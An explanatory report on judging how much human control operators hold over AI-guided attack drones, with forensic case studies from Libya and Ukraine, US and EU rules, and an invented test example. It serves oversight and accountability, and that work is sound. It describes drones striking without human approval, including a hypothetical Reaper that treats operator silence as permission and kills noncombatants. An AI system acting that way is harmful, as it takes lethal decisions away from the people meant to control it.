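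They divide responsibility with the *Shapley value*, a method from game theory that averages each party's contribution over every order in which the parties could have acted. If vehicle A alone had braked, the risk of a crash would have fallen by 0.8. If vehicle B had already braked, A's braking would have reduced the risk by a further 0.48. A's responsibility is the average of these two reductions, 0.64. The same calculation gives B 0.24, and the remaining 0.12 is the risk that would have been left even if both had braked. A has more responsibility because its better brakes made it more able to prevent the crash.

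Suppose better-tuned software would have avoided mislabelling the tractor 90 per cent of the time. If the operator, with a poor picture and little time, could have caught the error only 30 per cent of the time, the method assigns 0.165 to the operator and 0.765 to the software. If a clear picture and ample time had raised the operator's chance to 90 per cent, each would get 0.495. The operator did the same thing in both cases, but had more power to prevent the strike in the second. The assessor can estimate that power from timing tests and seeded errors. The software's figure is harder to justify because the software was fixed, so someone must specify how else it could have been designed.

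Qi, Schölkopf and Jin (2024), in *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration*, criticise Shapley methods because a party that contributes more to a task can receive more of the blame. They use a structural causal model, a set of equations specifying which variables affect which others, to compare humans working with AI to humans working alone. If crews without the software would attack the wrong object in 4 per cent of cases and crews with it do so in 7 per cent, introducing the software has a blameworthiness of 0.03. They reduce this figure to allow for any gain in efficiency.

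Their framework classifies a single error by whether a human working alone would also have made it. It covers systems in which the AI decides when it is confident and refers uncertain cases to a person. Suppose the software struck the tractor without referring the case. If people who see the same footage without a label recognise a tractor, the error was avoidable, and the framework assigns responsibility to the AI and whoever designed the rule for referring cases. If they also see a tank, the error was inevitable, but the framework assigns responsibility in the same way, on the ground that the AI should have referred the case. Because a referral would have changed nothing, the second assignment applies a rule about how AI systems ought to behave and does not measure who affected the outcome.

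These alternatives suit yes-or-no decisions better than steering. *Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions* (2025) proposes a measure for parties that move around each other, based on how far one party reduces the actions open to another. An assessor might adapt this idea to a pilot and software that steer the same drone, but would first have to establish which manoeuvres were still possible at each moment, which an approval log doesn't record.

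## Judging a drone that left no logs

Measuring catch rates, response times and the operator's share requires either logs or a drone that can be tested. An outside investigator may have neither, only burnt wreckage, a phone video and a claim by one of the armies. The investigator has to use these to work out whether a human could have intervened after launch and whether the software chose the target. Evidence that answers one of these questions often doesn't answer the other.

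### What each kind of evidence can show

No published standard ranks the evidence, so the order below is a matter of judgement.

| Evidence, strongest first | Could a human intervene after launch? | Did the software choose the target? |
|---|---|---|
| Code and data from the drone's computer | Strong, if the code for receiving commands survives | Strong on what the software could choose; decisive only with a record of the flight |
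| Electronics in a complete wreck | Strong | Weak, because navigation also needs a camera and a computer |
| Radio recordings | Fairly strong, if they cover every band the drone could use | None |
| Testimony | Depends on the witness's access and interests | Depends on the witness's access and interests |
| Video of the attack | Weak | Weak |
| Manuals and brochures | Weak, because they list modes, not which one was on | Weak, for the same reason |

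The drone's memory may hold a route, terrain images and a list of the objects its software recognises. The memory has to come from the drone that made the strike, because two drones of the same model can carry different software.

Missing hardware is harder to interpret than hardware found in the wreck, because an antenna may be just a few centimetres of wire and an explosion can throw it clear. Drones that failed to explode are better evidence, and several damaged wrecks are better than one. If explosions removed all trace of the radio from one wreck in three, they would remove it from all four of a group of four wrecks only about 1 per cent of the time.

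An investigator also has to look for a thin optical fibre, because pilots steer some drones through one that unwinds behind the aircraft. These drones need no antenna and send no radio signal. They are common enough to make this check worthwhile. According to the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*, both armies turned to producing more of them when machine-learning drones proved difficult to develop.

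Detecting no radio signals from a drone is weaker evidence that it flew without human control than finding that it had no radio. A silent drone isn't sending its pilot live video by radio, but it may still be able to receive an order to turn back. A drone that uses the mobile phone network may also go unnoticed among ordinary phones, and the phone company's records would then be more useful than a radio scanner.

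Video mostly shows how a drone flew. If the drone repeatedly corrects its course within a twentieth of a second of a car's swerve, no human is steering it, but a human may have marked the car earlier and then let target lock steer.

Witnesses who set up the drone know things that investigators can't learn from the wreckage. Many also have something to gain from what they say. A supplier may want to sell drones, for example, or an army may want its enemy to look reckless. A statement that could get the speaker into trouble deserves somewhat more weight.

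### Why a missing radio doesn't prove that the drone chose

If a complete wreck has neither a radio nor a cable, nobody could have intervened after launch, but a human may still have chosen the target. Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* points out that a drone without an antenna could be following a route someone programmed.

A drone with a camera and a powerful computer may use them only to find its way to a point that a planner picked. According to the Institute for the Study of War, Russian drone experts claim that the Tyuvik's autopilot navigates with stored maps and image recognition. Such a drone uses AI throughout the flight to compare the ground below with its stored pictures, and it needs neither satellite navigation nor a pilot.

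Evidence helps only if it is more likely under one explanation than the other. Suppose an investigator starts out thinking it equally likely that a drone flew to stored coordinates or chose its own target. If 95 per cent of each type lack an antenna, finding no antenna leaves the odds at 50–50. But suppose the investigator finds software for attacking certain types of object, which 90 per cent of target-choosing drones carry and 15 per cent of the others do, perhaps with the function switched off. This finding is six times as likely if the drone chose its target, so the probability that it did rises to 6/7, or about 86 per cent. These percentages are invented, but an investigator who writes down real estimates will notice when a striking discovery supports both explanations equally.

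### The Kargu-2 in Libya

The Kargu-2 is a Turkish quadcopter that dives at its target and explodes. The claim that it attacked people autonomously comes from the UN Panel of Experts on Libya, whose March 2021 report covers an offensive near Tripoli a year earlier. Rešlová reproduces the relevant paragraphs, along with experts' comments to The Verge, in *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, part of a casebook of the International Committee of the Red Cross.

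The panel wrote that unmanned combat aircraft "or" lethal autonomous weapons such as the Kargu-2 hunted down supply convoys and retreating troops loyal to Khalifa Haftar. It added that the autonomous weapons could attack without a data link to an operator, "in effect, a true 'fire, forget and find' capability". The word "or" leaves unclear which weapon made which attack, and the ability to attack without a link isn't evidence that anyone used it. The passage cites an annex on the Kargu-2 but describes no code, radio recording or wreckage that would show which mode a particular drone was flying in.

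The Kargu-2 has a manual mode, so pilots may instead have flown the drones by hand or picked the targets themselves. Other weapons may also have caused the casualties. Jack McDonald, a war studies lecturer at King's College London, noted that the same fighting involved long-range missiles and howitzers. He thought the Kargu-2 could operate autonomously, but said "we don't necessarily know if it was." Zachary Kallenborn, an analyst of drone warfare, read the report as heavily implying autonomous use, but said a Kargu-2 looks exactly the same in either mode.

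Statements from the manufacturer, STM, don't settle the matter. The company had advertised onboard machine-learning software for use against vehicles and people, but after the UN report it denied that the drone could strike autonomously, according to Shephard Media's *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability*. Both statements could be true if the software only tracks targets an operator has marked.

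The published evidence doesn't prove that killer robots hunted people, though headlines in 2021 said they might have done so for the first time. Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021) describes the report behind those headlines more cautiously, as evidence of a possible use that doesn't establish whether autonomous weapons killed anyone.

### The V2U, with and without a radio

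The evidence about Russia's V2U drone includes captured hardware. On 9 June 2025, Ukraine's military intelligence service published an inventory of the drone's parts. It claimed that the drone's key feature was the ability "to autonomously search for and select targets using artificial intelligence" (quoted in Hubina, 2025, *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone*).

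The parts included a camera, a satellite-navigation module, a laser sensor pointing at the ground and a small Chinese computer built around a Jetson Orin, a processor module that Nvidia sells for robots and image recognition. Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025) relays a suggestion that the laser sensor compares the shape of the terrain with a stored map. All of this equipment would suit a drone that only has to find its way to coordinates.

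Even the list of parts changes as sources repeat it. Hubina identifies the Chinese computer as a Leetop A203, while Long War Journal calls it a Leetop A603. The difference hardly matters for judging who chose the target, but it is a reason to work from photographs of the parts.

The V2U of mid-2025 did have a radio. Calibre Defence's *Russia's V2U autonomous drone is striking targets in Ukraine* reports that the drone carried a Ukrainian SIM card, which let an operator fly it by hand over a Ukrainian mobile network. In any attack by that version, therefore, either the software or an operator watching live video may have chosen the targets. Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian radio specialist, reported that on 24 May 2025 seven V2Us circled above the village of Velykyi Burluk and then dived towards cars and people in its market place. The SIM cards' data traffic during those minutes would help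 to show whether software or operators chose those targets, because live video uses far more data than an occasional position report.

Calibre Defence also doubts that the software could make every choice the intelligence service's wording suggests. An armoured vehicle looks unlike anything else in a field, but soldiers on both sides often drive civilian cars, and it is unclear what the Russians had trained the drone to attack.

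Later versions seem to lack the radio. In her opinion article, McAuliffe writes that variants from late 2025 had no external communications hardware, which she takes to mean that operators had no control. She names no source, but her account fits the Ukrainian analysis that Bondar cites. Beskrestnov has also described V2Us with no control antenna. These accounts all appear to rest on Ukrainian examinations of captured drones, so they aren't independent.

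If they are right, nobody could call back a late-2025 V2U after launch. The conclusion that it then chose its own target rests on the intelligence service's claim about the software. The public accounts of the V2U include no code to support that claim, and a drone with the same parts could also have flown to stored coordinates. An investigator needs to record the two versions separately, because one had an operator link and the other apparently did not.

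### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

The strike of 6 July 2026 has the strongest published evidence of the four cases. The drone was a Molniya, a mass-produced Russian fixed-wing model. Ukrainian officers, drone experts and forensic investigators told the New York Times that its software picked the final target.

Shortly before the strike, Beskrestnov had reported a Molniya that carried a camera and a computer but no control antenna. He had previously seen this combination only on the V2U, according to UNIAN. Digi24's *O dronă rusă de tip „Molniya”, utilizată în atacul asupra Ucrainei* adds that he believes both armies are at an early stage of testing autonomous target selection in combat.

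Outsiders have been able to check only limited evidence. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) reports that officials showed two largely intact drones to the newspaper's journalists, who photographed an Nvidia module in each. Nvidia confirmed that the modules were Jetson Orins, which identifies the computers but doesn't show what they did. The wreckage of the drone that killed the three civilians doesn't appear in the article.

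The code separates this case from the V2U. Investigators found terrain images for navigation alongside the list of target types. A drone that only flies to coordinates could use the images but would have little use for the list. The summaries differ on where the evidence came from. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine* describes modules recovered both from this attack and from intact test drones. Rzeczpospolita says the two drones the journalists saw came from earlier attacks. If all the code came from those two, it would show only what similar drones could do.

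The rival explanation is that planners stored the exact point to hit and the drone used its terrain images to get there. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* reports that the drone failed to get around a building near the station. The crash makes a stored target point hard to rule out, because a hole in an apartment wall fits both explanations, while a hit on a propane tank would at least have shown what the drone was aiming at. Even a list that includes propane tanks doesn't establish that the software detected one on that flight.

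Further strikes could provide the missing evidence. Tom's Hardware reports that defenders have propped plastic sheeting at odd angles around propane tanks to confuse image recognition, which accidentally creates a version of the changed-scene test. If the drones fly to stored points, the sheeting shouldn't affect where they hit. If they recognise tanks by appearance, covered tanks should suffer fewer hits than uncovered ones at similar stations. An investigator could make this comparison without access to the drones' code, but would need many strikes and would have to allow for the netting that defenders have also put up.

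Meduza, The Insider, Tom's Hardware and Rzeczpospolita all relay the same New York Times investigation, so their agreement adds no confirmation. Rzeczpospolita reports Bondar's view that the strike would be the first documented case of its kind if the findings hold up, while The Insider and Tom's Hardware leave out that condition. The software probably chose the target, but confirming this would require independent specialists to examine the memory of the drone that hit the building.

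### Ten quadcopters near Chasiv Yar

The public evidence for the Ukrainian test is almost entirely the word of one man, Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a drone maker and supplier. He described it to New Scientist at a press event hosted by the Ukrainian embassy. The magazine published his claim on 10 June 2026, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026), about two years after the alleged test near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar.

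According to Kokhanovskyy's account, relayed by the Ukrainian site dev.ua, the quadcopters flew a programmed route of 3 to 5 kilometres in about ten minutes and then switched to "Terminator mode", in which an AI model searched for targets. Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026) quotes him as saying that there was "no connection to the drone at all", so nobody could watch. Human pilots later flew reconnaissance drones over the area, and someone concluded from what the pilots saw that the quadcopters had killed "a couple of soldiers" and destroyed a truck.

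The later flight can show bodies and a wrecked truck, but not what hit them. Chasiv Yar was heavily contested, so artillery or a piloted drone could have hit them before or after the quadcopters arrived. A picture from just before the test would narrow the possibilities, and drone fragments in the truck would narrow them further. Kokhanovskyy's account also doesn't explain what happened to most of the ten drones. A couple of soldiers and a truck make about three targets, and the other drones may have missed, crashed or found nothing. McAuliffe also questions whether drones that reportedly followed a program really selected their targets.

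The interview is weaker evidence than Tom's Hardware suggests when it calls it the most compelling yet that humans have died at the sole discretion of an AI, because a supplier gains from a story about how deadly his drones are. In his favour, the story is awkward for Ukraine, which officially bars AI from the final stage of an attack. The government hasn't confirmed the test, according to Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026). If Kokhanovskyy described the mode correctly, nobody could intervene and the software had to choose. But no wreckage, code, video or mission file is public, so the evidence is weaker than in the Zaporizhzhia case, and the deaths are less certain than the launch.

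### Pittman's proposal to judge autonomy by behaviour

Pittman (2024), in *A Measure for Level of Autonomy Based on Observable System Behavior*, proposes comparing what a machine does with what a human would do, and treating a larger difference as a sign of greater autonomy. Unlike most measures of autonomy, this one doesn't require knowledge of the machine's goals or access to its internal workings.

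The method works in four steps:

1. Build a table of human behaviour. For a turn, it would record the direction, speed, duration and angle.
2. Observe the machine with sensors, and list each of its actions that also appears in the table.
3. Check that the observed list and the human list contain the same kinds of action. If they don't, the method gives no result.
4. Count the changes needed to turn one sequence into the other. This number is called the *edit distance*.

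A score below 2 means level 1, a score from 2 to 2.9 means level 2, and so on up to 5.9, the top of level 5. Pittman treats the result as a minimum because a machine may be capable of more than observers see it do.

Suppose the table lists a human pilot who turns once and then dives, while the observed drone turns four times and then dives. In the simplest version of the count, the three extra turns give a score of 3, so the drone is at least level 3. But a human pilot who couldn't decide whether to attack might also circle three more times. Unless the count is adjusted for flight length, a drone that circles for longer also gets a higher level without making any more decisions.

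Nobody has tested the measure on real drones. Pittman presents it as a theoretical framework that still needs a prototype, and notes that the example table, for a turning car, wouldn't apply to an unmanned aircraft. A drone version would need recordings of human pilots flying each manoeuvre, preferably made with the same instruments that later observe the unknown drone. It would also need reliable sensor data. Pittman warns that biased or deliberately misleading input could distort the score, as might happen if engineers made a drone imitate a nervous pilot.

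Even if the measure worked, it would show how unlike a human the drone flies, which is a poor guide to who chose the target. An autopilot flying to coordinates picked by a human planner might score high because it holds a straight line, while a drone that chooses every target itself might score low because it learned to fly from recordings of human pilots. The measure might help an air-defence crew guess whether jamming a drone's radio link is worth trying, but it can't replace the contents of the drone's memory as evidence of who made the decision.

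### The minimum record

Small Wars Journal warns that drones without a data link may leave no operator logs or video, which makes violations harder to verify and easier to deny. Five entries would let a later investigator settle most of the questions that the four cases leave open:

| Entry | What it should contain | What it would settle |
|---|---|---|
| Operator commands | Every command in flight, plus the coordinates, search area and object types set before launch | Whether a human had already chosen the target |
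| Machine proposals | Each object the software considered, its score and the one selected | Whether the software chose between objects |
| Link state | When the command link and the video link each worked | Until when a human could intervene |
| Software version | An archived copy, with a digital fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the code | What the software would do with the same input |
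| Synchronised times | One clock for all entries, or the measured difference between clocks | Who acted first |

Clock errors can reverse who appears to have chosen first. Suppose the drone's log shows the software selecting a truck at 14:03:07, and the ground station's log shows the operator marking the same truck at 14:03:06. The operator seems to have chosen first. But if the ground station's clock was two seconds behind the drone's, the operator marked the truck at 14:03:08, after the software had selected it.

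A log of the drone's proposals takes little storage. At 100 bytes per proposal and 30 proposals a second, a 20-minute flight produces 3.6 megabytes, about the size of one phone photo. The bigger problem is that an attack drone destroys its memory when it explodes. If the drone has a working link, it can send its log entries to the ground as it flies. Without one, it could switch on a small transmitter just before impact and send only its final selection, though the enemy could detect the brief signal.

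The rest of the record can stay at the launch site. The crew can save the mission settings and software before take-off and give digital fingerprints of both to someone outside the unit, so that nobody can change the files undetected after a bad strike. Even if nothing else survived, these files would show whether the crew had stored a single aim point or only an area and a list of object types.

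## Deciding how much human control is enough

An investigator with a complete record might establish that an operator catches 40 per cent of the software's errors and can intervene in time in nine cases out of ten. Whether that is enough depends on what pass mark someone chooses. American and European laws and official policies contain conditions that an assessor can test, but they don't set a pass mark for either measure.

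### The American directive

The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), classifies weapons by who selects the target. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. A semi-autonomous one is "intended to only engage individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected. Its software may find, track and identify potential targets, time the shot and steer the weapon, as long as the operator still selects the targets.

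A "specific target group" is a discrete group, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, not a general class of target or a particular model of tank. A drone sent to hit any armoured vehicle in a valley is therefore autonomous, however carefully the commander defined the area.

If a tracker sometimes switches to the wrong truck, the weapon may still be semi-autonomous, because the definition classifies the design by what is "intended" and nobody intended the switch. An assessor therefore still has to measure how often the drone hits something the operator didn't choose.

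Operators of "operator-supervised" autonomous weapons can step in and end an engagement before "unacceptable levels of damage occur". This is an on-the-loop arrangement with a deadline for intervening, but the directive doesn't specify what damage is unacceptable.

The classification determines how much scrutiny a weapon gets. Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and from three before fielding. This requirement doesn't apply to semi-autonomous weapons or to certain operator-supervised systems that attack equipment rather than people, such as those defending a base against a mass attack. A weapon with both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes needs the review, and an approved weapon needs it if its algorithms or intended targets later change substantially. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in cases of urgent military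 need.

US Defense Department Directive 3000.09 requires both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but it doesn't define "appropriate". Just Security reports that in 2016 the US mission to the United Nations called the vagueness deliberate, because the right level changes with the weapon's operating environment. That is a good reason not to set a single numerical minimum for all weapons, but it doesn't rule out setting one for each weapon and use.

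The directive comes close to requiring such numbers. It makes one Pentagon office responsible for overseeing research priorities that include "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability" for autonomy. Those thresholds would apply to the machine's performance, however, so a machine could meet them all even if its operator approved everything. Before a weapon is fielded, the three officials must also verify that its interface, training and procedures have been shown to allow appropriate human judgment. They could request a test with seeded errors, but the directive doesn't require one.

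Other, more concrete conditions require a weapon to complete its attack within a period and an area consistent with the commander's intentions, or else end the attack or request further input from the operator. Its interface must show the system's status and make clear which actions the operator has to perform.

### Changes to the American rules in 2026

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued on 5 June, gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and ordered annual reviews after that. No new edition is publicly known, but the wording above is from January 2023, so an assessor should check which edition is in force.

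The direction of the change is disputed. In a letter to the defence secretary, Senator Gallego (2026) asked what safeguards would accompany any revision that shortens testing or limits commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgement. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, the Senate Armed Services Committee has endorsed a draft defence bill that would write "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law. This would make the phrase harder to remove, but it wouldn't make it easier to test whether the requirement is met. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* notes that the bill doesn't spell out what such judgement would look like.

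Military doctrine may be moving from requiring human consent towards giving humans a veto. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg story, reports that unpublished targeting guidance approved in April describes future systems in which "AI initiates actions with human monitoring", in contrast to current systems, in which a human initiates the action. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. If a future system acts unless someone objects, the assessor will need to know how often its monitors object to wrong actions.

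### European and international rules

As of 2025, the EU's civil drone regulation (2019/947) calls an operation autonomous if the remote pilot cannot intervene. An assessor can test this by sending a command at each stage of the flight and checking whether the drone obeys. But the definition doesn't set a minimum time for the pilot to intervene. If a pilot has only half a second to stop a landing, the drone would accept the command, but no human could send it in time.

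The UN talks on autonomous weapons have produced nothing to test yet. They are held under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 member states and decides by consensus, so any one country can block a decision. At the review conference that ended on 21 November 2026, about 100 countries supported binding rules, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposed approach.

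Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the compromise gives government experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. The UN's disarmament chief called this a significant achievement. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a mandate to negotiate a treaty, which 163 states had called for in a UN committee the month before. The Red Cross wants to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that directly target people, and to limit the rest.

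Existing humanitarian law still applies in the meantime. Anews lists the duties to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate civilian harm and take feasible precautions. These duties give an assessor reasons to examine a drone's operator, but they don't set a threshold for how much human control is enough.

The table shows how far measurement can go with each condition:

| Condition | Possible test | What someone still has to decide |
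|---|---|---|
| US: an operator selected the target | Silence, link-cut and changed-scene tests | How often the drone may hit something else |
| US: the operator can end an attack before unacceptable damage | Timed trials | What damage is unacceptable, and how often the operator may be late |
| US: the attack stays within the intended time and area | Share of test flights that exceed the limits | What share is tolerable |
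| US: appropriate levels of human judgment | None that follows from the wording | Which measures to use, and every pass mark |
| EU: the remote pilot can intervene | Commands sent at each stage of flight | How much time a pilot needs |
| UN: no agreed text yet | None | Everything |

### Meaningful human control over each attack

The term "meaningful human control" comes from a 2013 report by Article 36, a British campaign group. Lena Trabucco, a specialist in AI and international law, summarises its three elements in an essay for the Modern War Institute at West Point. The operator and the planners must have adequate information about the target area, why the system suggested the target, the mission's aims and the weapon's effects. A human must take a positive action to start the attack. And the people who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the result.

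The lawyer Daniele Amoroso and the philosopher Guglielmo Tamburrini give the idea a firmer basis by asking what human control is for. They argue that a human should stop malfunctions from harming civilians, remain legally answerable, and ensure that a moral agent makes life-and-death decisions. They favour a strict default in which humans choose the targets, and would allow less control only where states have agreed to it for particular weapons and uses.

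The argument for human control over each attack is that the relevant facts can be specific to that attack. For example, a planner can't account for a child who arrives at the target after launch.

Trabucco objects that the law already requires attackers to gather information, that requiring a positive action gives up the speed armies want from autonomy, and that accountability comes too late to affect how the weapon behaves. Her objection about speed is the most serious, because people can die during a mass attack if approval is slow. Her objection about information matters less to an assessor, who has to check whether the operator gets the information, whichever rule requires it.

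A harder case for Article 36 is an operator who has a clear picture and 20 seconds for each decision but never catches an error. All three elements are present, because the operator has the information, presses the button and is accountable, yet every wrong proposal leads to a strike. This operator does fail Amoroso and Tamburrini's standard, because someone who never catches a malfunction can't protect civilians from one. To apply that standard, an assessor would have to measure how often the operator catches errors and decide how high that rate should be.

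### Judgement spread over design, command and operation

Trabucco's alternative begins with a hypothetical strike. An MQ-9 Reaper, a large armed drone, detects enemy forces in a vehicle in a remote place. Its software predicts that the vehicle will enter a residential area in 15 seconds and prompts the operators to authorise a strike. The operator is still deliberating with three seconds left, and when there is no answer with one second left, the drone attacks and kills six noncombatants.

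Trabucco wants to examine human judgement in design and development, in operational planning, and in the engagement itself. She argues that asking only whether the operator had meaningful control is a mistake, because developers built the system and a campaign planner brought it into the area and authorised it to strike in remote places.

The details of the scenario support her. The operator had at most 14 seconds. The FAA's figures give pilots of crewed aircraft 10.5 seconds just to react to another aircraft, and deciding whether to kill the people in a vehicle is surely harder. But the lack of time matters less than what the drone did when it got no answer. The message looked like a request for consent, but the software treated silence as permission. Whoever wrote or accepted that rule had decided in advance what would happen whenever an operator hesitated. If silence had meant "don't strike",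 the same 14 seconds would have been enough to prevent the deaths, though the target would have been lost.

A silence test would have revealed the rule before anyone deployed the drone. The scenario therefore shows why tests of the operator's role are useful, and why an assessor should also look beyond the operator. It doesn't specify whether the software misidentified the people in the vehicle or failed to detect others nearby, so we can't tell which earlier judgement was at fault.

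Just Security's *Embedded Human Judgment in the Age of Autonomous Weapons*, which summarises a three-part series in *International Law Studies*, develops the same approach. Designers influence the result through the training data and the operator's screen. In Trabucco's example, an operator may respond differently to "95 per cent likely to be an enemy" than to a display that stresses the 5 per cent chance of a mistake. Commanders can limit a weapon to one area, one category of target or a fixed period. Operators guide the weapon, observe it and end attacks that go wrong, but in some ways they have the least control of the three.

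This approach is useful when an operator never catches an error, because the designers might change the screen, or the commander might restrict the drone to an empty stretch of sea, where a wrong label does less harm. But neither can notice that the software has just labelled a particular tractor as a tank. If any human judgement at any stage were enough, every drone would count as under human control, because people designed all of them.

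Trabucco doesn't claim that the stages add up to meaningful control, and she leaves open whether a developer's choices are enough. The Just Security article recommends that states specify who exercises judgement, where and when, which is close to what a decision table records. An assessor can then check each person's contribution. For example, a commander who relies on operators to catch mistakes should know what share of mistakes they catch.

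### What a human in the loop is worth

An operator who simply follows the software and never catches an error has a share of zero, but the rule is still satisfied because every strike needs that operator's consent. This case fits Douer and Meyer's warning that having a human in the loop can be misleading.

A tiny share of control is not enough reason to remove the human operator, who may still save a life by catching one rare error. No one should require a minimum share, because a manufacturer could meet it by installing worse software. The assessor should therefore report the share without a pass mark, and set pass marks for timing and for catching errors.

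### Choosing the pass marks

A required catch rate is really a decision about how many wrong strikes to accept. The expected number is

wrong strikes = proposals × software's error rate × (1 − catch rate)

If a crew receives 1,000 strike proposals a month and 2 per cent are wrong, a crew that catches 80 per cent of the errors would let four wrong strikes through each month. A crew that catches 95 per cent would let one through. If better software cut the error rate to 1 per cent, a crew that catches 80 per cent would let two through.

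Whether four, two or one is acceptable is a policy choice that no calculation can settle. The people with authority over the operation should make that choice and sign it before they see any results, because otherwise they may be tempted to pick a mark the drone has already met. A company whose delivery drone might land on the wrong lawn can reasonably accept a lower catch rate than an army can.

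Small samples also require a rule for uncertainty. An operator passes only if the low end of the range of plausible true rates meets the required rate, and fails only if the high end falls below it. Any other result is "not established". For example, an operator who catches 50 of 60 seeded errors has a measured rate of 83 per cent, but the true rate could be as low as about 73 per cent. If the required rate is 80 per cent, the result is "not established".

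### Why a good score can't make up for a failed condition

An operator corrects a wrong proposal only if the operator recognises the error, the command arrives in time and the drone accepts it. The chance of a correction therefore can't be higher than the chance of the least likely of these three events. This holds even if the events are related, as when jamming both delays and blurs the picture.

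Averaging the scores for command acceptance, timeliness and error recognition can hide a complete failure in one of them. If a drone always accepted commands and its operator was always in time but never recognised an error, the average would be 67 per cent, even though no errors were corrected.

Averages over operating modes can hide the same problem. Suppose an operator catches 93 per cent of errors in the mode used for nine attacks in ten, and 3 per cent in the mode used for the tenth. The overall rate is 84 per cent, which would meet a mark of 80, but almost every error in the second mode leads to a strike. The assessor therefore needs a separate verdict for each decision in each mode, and can reach it in this order:

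1. Check whether an operator's command can change the outcome at all. If it can't, find out whether someone settled the matter before launch.
2. Check whether the operator is in time often enough.
3. Check whether the operator catches enough errors without rejecting too many correct proposals.
4. Report the operator's share, along with any evidence of why a check failed.

After a clear failure on one check, later checks can't change the verdict, though they may help explain it. Some trade-offs are still legitimate. A commander may accept more rejected targets in exchange for fewer wrong strikes, because both are undesirable outcomes rather than conditions for control.

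### An invented drone, from tests to finding

The Plover is an imaginary attack quadcopter whose software marks vehicles as targets. In confirm mode, it circles until the pilot approves or rejects the marked vehicle. In countdown mode, it attacks after 20 seconds unless the pilot vetoes the strike. An attack in either mode begins with a 12-second dive, which continues even if the drone loses its link to the pilot.

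An imaginary defence ministry has set three pass marks in advance. All of them are assumptions for this example, and another ministry could choose differently:

- The operator must be in time on at least 95 per cent of occasions.
- The operator must catch at least 80 per cent of wrong proposals.
- The operator must reject no more than 10 per cent of correct proposals.

Over several weeks, one pilot works through 1,200 proposals in each mode in a simulator, including 60 errors planted as tests. Separate trials, including 60 dives with an unarmed drone on a closed range, measure timing.

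| Decision | Can a command change the outcome? | In time | Errors caught | Correct proposals rejected | Verdict on the pilot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which vehicle to attack, confirm mode | Yes, and no strike happens without one | 60 of 60 | 56 of 60 | 46 of 1,140 | Effective decision-maker |
| Which vehicle to attack, countdown mode | Yes, but only a veto | 60 of 60 | 2 of 60 | 6 of 1,140 | Not effective |
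| Whether to break off the dive, link working | Yes | 33 of 60 | Not tested | Not tested | Not effective |
| Whether to break off the dive, link lost | No | – | – | – | Not effective |

In confirm mode, the results are good enough even after allowing for chance. The pilot's true catch rate is probably at least 85 per cent, and the true on-time rate is probably at least 95 per cent.

In countdown mode, the pilot has time to veto every strike but rarely does. The pilot misses 58 of the software's 60 errors and makes 6 needless vetoes, for a total of 64 wrong results, 4 more than the software alone would have produced. When the assessor shows the pilot 60 similar pictures without the software's labels, the pilot identifies 55 correctly, so the picture is clear enough. The pilot probably misses errors because a strike proceeds unless the pilot acts, as under the veto arrangement in the four-drone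 experiment. In practice, an assessor should expect a smaller difference than the one between the Plover's two modes.

The simulator also showed 1,200 unmarked vehicles in each mode. The pilot attacked 24 of them in confirm mode and none in countdown mode. The pilot's share is therefore 28 per cent in confirm mode and 3 per cent in countdown mode. The 28 per cent is higher than it would be in a normal mission, because the seeded errors gave the pilot more to reject.

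The assessor's written finding could read as follows:

> This finding covers the Plover with software version 4.2, flown by one trained pilot in daylight. The ministry set the pass marks before the tests. In confirm mode, the pilot is the effective decision-maker about which vehicle the drone attacks. The drone did not strike without approval, and the pilot caught 56 of 60 seeded errors and rejected 4 per cent of correct proposals. In countdown mode, the software is the effective decision-maker. The pilot had time to veto every strike but let 58 of 60 wrong ones proceed, and poor picture quality does not explain this. Once the dive begins, the pilot cannot reliably stop the attack. The pilot intervened in time in 33 of 60 trials with a working link and cannot intervene without one, so the choice made before the dive stands, whether the pilot or the software made it. The finding does not extend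 to other pilots, night flights or later software, and it does not determine whether either mode is lawful.

The ministry could change part of this finding by choosing a different pass mark. If it required a catch rate of 90 per cent, the verdict on confirm mode would become "not established", because the pilot's true rate might be only 85 per cent. Countdown mode would fail under any pass mark above 10 per cent, because the pilot's true catch rate in that mode is unlikely to be higher than that.

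Under the American directive, confirm mode is semi-autonomous because the pilot selects each vehicle, and the dive after a lost link doesn't change that. Countdown mode is autonomous because the drone can select and attack a vehicle with no input from the pilot. Since the Plover has both modes, it would need the senior review before development and again before fielding. If the ministry removed countdown mode, the drone would no longer need that review, and the pilot would have to approve every strike.
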